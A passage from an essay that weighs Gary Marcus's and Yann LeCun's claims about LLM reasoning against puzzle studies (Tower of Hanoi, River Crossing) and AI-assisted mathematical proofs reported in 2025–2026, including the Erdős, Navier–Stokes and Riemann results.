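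If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 8 disks require about 2,600 tokens and 12 disks 41,000, but 13 disks require 82,000, which exceeds the budget. The prompt also told the models to write complete lists of moves while thinking, so even 12 disks may have exceeded it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus granted that the researchers should have dealt with this, but answered that the models already failed at 8 disks, where length was no obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and added that models usually went wrong early, at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10 disks.

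In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan found a simpler reason for the shorter chains of thought. When he repeated the Hanoi test with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing the moves would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm and printed a wrong list without working out the moves. Chan suggests that reinforcement learning may encourage this, because it rewards models for writing programs and solving mathematics problems, but rarely for working through hundreds of steps themselves.

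This explains the falling effort better than a basic limit on reasoning does, and it explains early mistakes on the larger puzzles. It does not explain the failures at 8 disks, so Marcus is right that output limits account for only part of the result.

### Unsolvable river crossings

River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Chan and others pointed out that the original study included these sizes and gave the boat's capacity as three. A reader replied to Chan that the appendix seemed to allow for a larger boat, so it is unclear whether the models faced impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes from the revised paper and noted that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

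Marcus did not address this objection in his seven replies. He came closest when answering the complaint that the study used only four puzzles, at least one of them imperfect. He said that all four probably had flaws, but that together with dozens of earlier papers they supported the same conclusion. His answer is reasonable for River Crossing, since the early collapse remains when the impossible cases are removed.

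### Human failure

Marcus himself raised the next objection in his first essay. Many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, so failing at it doesn't by itself show an inability to reason. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a computer with gigabytes of it.

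Chan replied that this changes the subject. Chan could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a short program instead. By Marcus's standard for AGI, people don't have general intelligence, yet they make scientific discoveries. Marcus has a good case that nobody should rely on an unaided LLM for long calculations. But the concession weakens the argument that these failures show LLMs can't find new ideas, since people who find new ideas often fail in the same way.

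### Solving the puzzles with code

Some models that could not list the moves could write a program to list them. Marcus called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. But he doubted that writing the program showed understanding, since solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web and a model may reproduce one. He compared the test to a calculus exam, where software could give the answers but the teacher wants to know what the student understands. Chan asked why anyone should judge an LLM without its tools, given that ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter.

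A newer paper, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), separates writing code from copying it by generating puzzles at random, so their solutions could not be online. Each puzzle contains a hidden formula with many terms. Each term is the product of an on-off switch and three of twelve variables, all of them 0 or 1, and the formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 worked examples, and has to identify the three variables in the next term from 220 possible combinations. It must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out, and this calculation gets longer as more terms are found.

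With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10. With 127 known terms, each solved 3 of 100. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50 of 50 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49 of 50.

These results support Marcus's view that LLMs need symbolic tools for long, exact calculations, and show that strong models still needed them in 2026. They count against his suggestion that models merely retrieve the code. The programming techniques were probably familiar, but the models had to work out which calculation a new problem required and express it in general terms. Variables give a program the generality that Marcus found missing from neural networks, and here a neural network wrote the program. If an LLM with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, his argument is no longer a reason to expect such systems to fail.

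### A million moves without an error

Later work on the Tower of Hanoi helps explain the collapse. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team tried breaking the puzzle into parts with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well for up to seven disks but failed from eight on, so the method is not enough on its own.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

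The mathematics shows why voting matters so much. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability of completing s steps without error is

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and no voting (k = 1), a model has a 36% chance of completing 10 disks and practically no chance of completing 20. With k = 3, its chance of completing 20 disks is 99.9%. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

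Voting fails, however, if a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such mistakes in Checker Jumping, even though they gave the models the optimal strategy. Most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 chose wrongly more than half the time, so taking more votes didn't correct the error. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side and none with 13. When the researchers had it look eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it solved 76% of the puzzles with 13. The difficult steps mostly differed between models, so they don't seem to be inherent in the puzzle.

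This is better evidence for Marcus than the Tower of Hanoi is. A program that applies a rule is no more likely to make mistakes in a few positions than in the rest. The models seem to use an approximation of the rule that is excellent almost everywhere but consistently wrong in some places, much as Kambhampati suggested.

### Is a sudden collapse a failure of reasoning?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a system that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests approximate pattern matching.

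But small errors can also produce a sudden collapse, as their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, made this case in detail. They asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle, shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not help, and supplied a rule that determined which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They explain this by slight imprecision in how the network picks out the relevant earlier tokens, which builds up until it tips the model into a wrong choice. In a simple version of their formula,

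accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Suppose accuracy is 99% at some length. Doubling the length lowers it to 68%, and doubling it again lowers it to 25%. Since each extra disk doubles the solution, a model can go from near-perfect to mostly wrong within two disks while its underlying noise stays the same. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, and much better than one that treats errors at each token as independent, as LeCun's does. A good fit doesn't prove that they have found the cause, but it does show that a sudden collapse is no evidence of a switch from reasoning to pattern matching.

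### What the puzzles show about novelty

The models in Apple's study already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. They could state the algorithm and program it, and Meyerson and colleagues report that the strategy they gave in their prompt was the one LLMs most often suggest unprompted. Marcus wrote in his *Guardian* article on the study that such models often fail when they meet novelty beyond the limits of their training. The only novelty in going from 7 disks to 8 is that the solution is longer, since it requires no new idea.

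That kind of failure matters for any long argument that nobody checks, but much less when a model is trying to discover something and a checker can test each attempt. One success in a hundred attempts can then be enough, and a program can carry out the routine steps. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can lead a model to a method it did not already have. The experiments with invented languages and newly written puzzles, described earlier, test that more directly.

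River Crossing is more relevant because the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 moves, so accumulated errors can hardly explain a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this puzzle, though it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples of the larger river puzzles are rare online. Chan answered that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, even on Wikipedia, and that the puzzle is hard despite its short solution because the solver has to search among many possible crossings.

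However, Chan also noticed that the models did much better when the prompt used the puzzle's traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right although the chain of thought had never reached it, which suggests that the model had memorised the solution. Similarly, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models using superficial shortcuts to do well on visual analogy puzzles. Chan's observation was informal and concerned models that are now old, but it comes closer than anything else in the debate over Apple's study to the failure Marcus predicts, in which a model solves a problem in its familiar form and fails when only the names change.

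## How both responded to o3, AlphaEvolve, Olympiad gold and the proofs of 2026

### o3 and Marcus's prediction

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning that did unusually well on two tests. In ARC-AGI, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. o3 scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024. It had trained on some of the test's public practice puzzles, so the format was familiar. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, o3 scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Newer models have since passed both scores.

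Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, cites a prediction he made that month, that methods based on checking would help most in fields where answers are easy to check. The prediction has held up well. It also follows from the fact that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a checker. But it concerns where progress would be fastest, not how far it would go, so it leaves open whether a model can go beyond its data in those fields.

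### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores the result, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the novelty comes from search at run time, not from reinforcement learning on the model.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, often writes with Marcus but wrote *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) alone. He was impressed by the range of problems and by how few samples the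 system needed, thousands where its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions.

Davis doubted that the results mattered much to mathematicians. AlphaEvolve's most publicised discovery was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers the total could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Applied repeatedly to large n×n matrices, the method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.79, while the best known algorithms in theory take n^2.37. Davis also found the earlier work on the sphere problem more fruitful, because one of the papers that reached 592 did so through a general study of symmetry. He complained that DeepMind had not disclosed how much human effort and how many failed attempts the successes had taken.

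Marcus does not seem to have written about AlphaEvolve at length, but it fits his description of neurosymbolic AI, since a neural network proposes code and an ordinary program runs it. It also fits LeCun's description of systems that are "no longer pure LLMs". Neither man's argument rules out AlphaEvolve's discoveries, but those discoveries show that a language model's guesses can be good enough for a search to succeed where experts had stopped.

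### Olympiad gold

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Fortune (2026), AI began advancing rapidly on unsolved mathematics that summer.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard with systems that worked largely in Lean. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and people marked them afterwards. Both companies credited reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time, which Google used to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Marcus and Davis discussed the result in a joint essay. It bears on Marcus's case because no proof checker guided the models while they worked, though one may have helped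 to train them. But Olympiad problems have known solutions and draw on familiar techniques, so the medals are evidence of skill at new problems similar to those the models had practised.

No detailed response by LeCun to o3, AlphaEvolve or the medals is easy to find.

### The Erdős unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. It was the first famous open problem resolved by a language model. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Suitably scaled square grids give slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

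Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism. Most of his essay is an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who explains that the model wrote a very long chain of thought, from which mathematicians extracted the counterexample and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Newport relies on Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who had read the model's full output. According to Bloom, most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it, while the model used known techniques to pursue an approach that people had thought not worth their time, with "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of methods.

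The experiments with small models would lead one to expect this, since those models also extended and recombined practised skills much more readily than they developed new ones. But the recombination produced something that was in nobody's data. LeCun had said in March 2025 that LLMs cannot find new solutions to new problems, but this one did. The usual defence, that the system was more than an LLM, is also hard to use here, because Newport considered the main technical advance to be that a chain of thought produced the result without the elaborate surrounding software of earlier systems.

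Newport also thought that OpenAI was focusing on mathematics and programming because its models were less useful elsewhere. Marcus similarly complained in a post on X that outsiders didn't know how many problems such models had tried and failed to solve, and that success on checkable mathematics was no evidence of success on anything else. Failed attempts matter for judging how reliable a model is, but a single verified success is enough to show that it can find something new.

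### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for determining whether a flow that starts smoothly can ever reach infinite speed, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official wording allows a solution to include a smooth force.

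One can always pick a flow that blows up and then define the force f as whatever makes the equation balance, but f normally becomes infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. As it speeds up, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

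An internal model found this proof in September 2026, running as about 10,000 agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

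OpenAI's staff chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. These follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so on this account people managed the research but did not supply its mathematics.

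But people outside OpenAI had supplied much of it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had shown how to build a singularity by adding up infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the layers' combined force was not smooth enough to meet the prize rules. The agents completed the remaining step by making it smooth.

The result also applies only to fluids with an external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts care about fluids without one, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's construction cannot work without the force. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution with no external force. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*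 that Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete.

### The dispute over where the idea came from

Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on these equations for almost a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's models. By late August they had a Lean-checked proof of a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

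Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on external forces only after it learned of his and Alpöge's progress, according to Scientific American. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck denied their work had influenced OpenAI's. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the sessions in which he and Alpöge had entered their drafts. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying he got no answer. OpenAI later stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) points out that Buckmaster has not accused anyone of using his data.

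If the drafts did reach the training data, the agents started closer to the answer than it appeared. They would still have had to go further than the drafts, which covered the Euler equations and an unfinished proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Euler result also differed from the one in the drafts in that it had no external force. The rumour may have mattered more than any data, because a team that believes a problem is solvable will spend millions of dollars on it. Choosing the direction was also a large part of the Erdős discovery.

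### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The location of these zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude.

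The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

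Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they found the proof. Mathematicians had long known a proof of a similar statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One version, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on a function with repeated zeros, meaning that it equals zero several times over at the same point, which one detects by differentiating. Nobody knew how to differentiate whole numbers in the same way. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. There, a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, could take the place of repeated zeros. Claude proposed a chain of √X steps when counting primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far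 outpaced me near the finish line".

### Marcus's reading of the Riemann proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". In his essay, he accepts the proof but disputes what people inferred from it. He argues that AI could not have found it alone, that the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib, and that few other fields have anything like them. He compares the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

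Marcus wrongly gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, repeating Alpöge's claim. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted the day after the essay appeared that this figure was a joke and that the real one is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. It is still unreadable, so Marcus's complaint that it is inelegant still holds. His remark that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it is harder to defend, because Alpöge's statement describes some. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is too early to tell whether they will be useful elsewhere.

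Marcus is right about human guidance in this case. Alpöge chose the approach and worked on it with Claude over months. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis without such guidance, and it failed. But Anthropic reports that the attempt raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, a major result in itself.

The Navier–Stokes run weakens the general argument further. By OpenAI's account, people divided up the work and passed on the agents' findings but contributed no mathematical ideas. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's reporting. Human guidance evidently helps with the hardest problems, but models have found important new proofs with very little of it. Marcus could still correctly reply that the agents relied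 on a method people had invented, but most mathematicians do too.

His point about Lean needs a similar qualification. A proof of 17 million lines would have been useless without a way to check it. But the Erdős proof came from a chain of thought in ordinary language, and OpenAI's agents had reached their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra began to formalise it. A checker may have been essential to training in those cases, as Marcus's 2024 prediction implies, but it did not do the reasoning.

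The comparison with Deep Blue is apt in one respect, since winning at chess did not lead to success elsewhere and proving theorems might not either. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

Marcus had been more doubtful before. In September 2024 he criticised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Others were doubtful too. Days before the proof, the central estimate of its date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050.

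### LeCun: "still true"

LeCun has responded more briefly. In September 2026 he replied that his claim about LLMs was "still true", citing robots and driving. He expanded on this in Seoul on 12 October, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that no robot can do a task without training for it and no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He added that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict. No direct comment by him on the Riemann proof is easy to find.

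LeCun was already contrasting LLMs with teenage drivers in 2024, and he has always considered the physical world the harder problem. But his claim on the podcast, that LLMs cannot find new solutions to new problems, was about discovery, so robots and cars are not evidence for it. If "still true" refers to that claim, the proofs of 2026 are direct evidence against it. If it refers to acting in the physical world, he may well be right, but he has stopped defending his claim about discovery, which the evidence contradicts.

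LeCun's explanation for the success in mathematics, that proofs are predictable, is also doubtful. Each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones and is predictable in that sense, but the choice of approach is not. Nobody predicted a chain of √X theta lifts, and most experts on the Erdős problem expected the opposite answer. A better explanation is that a program can check a proof, so Marcus has the stronger account on this point.
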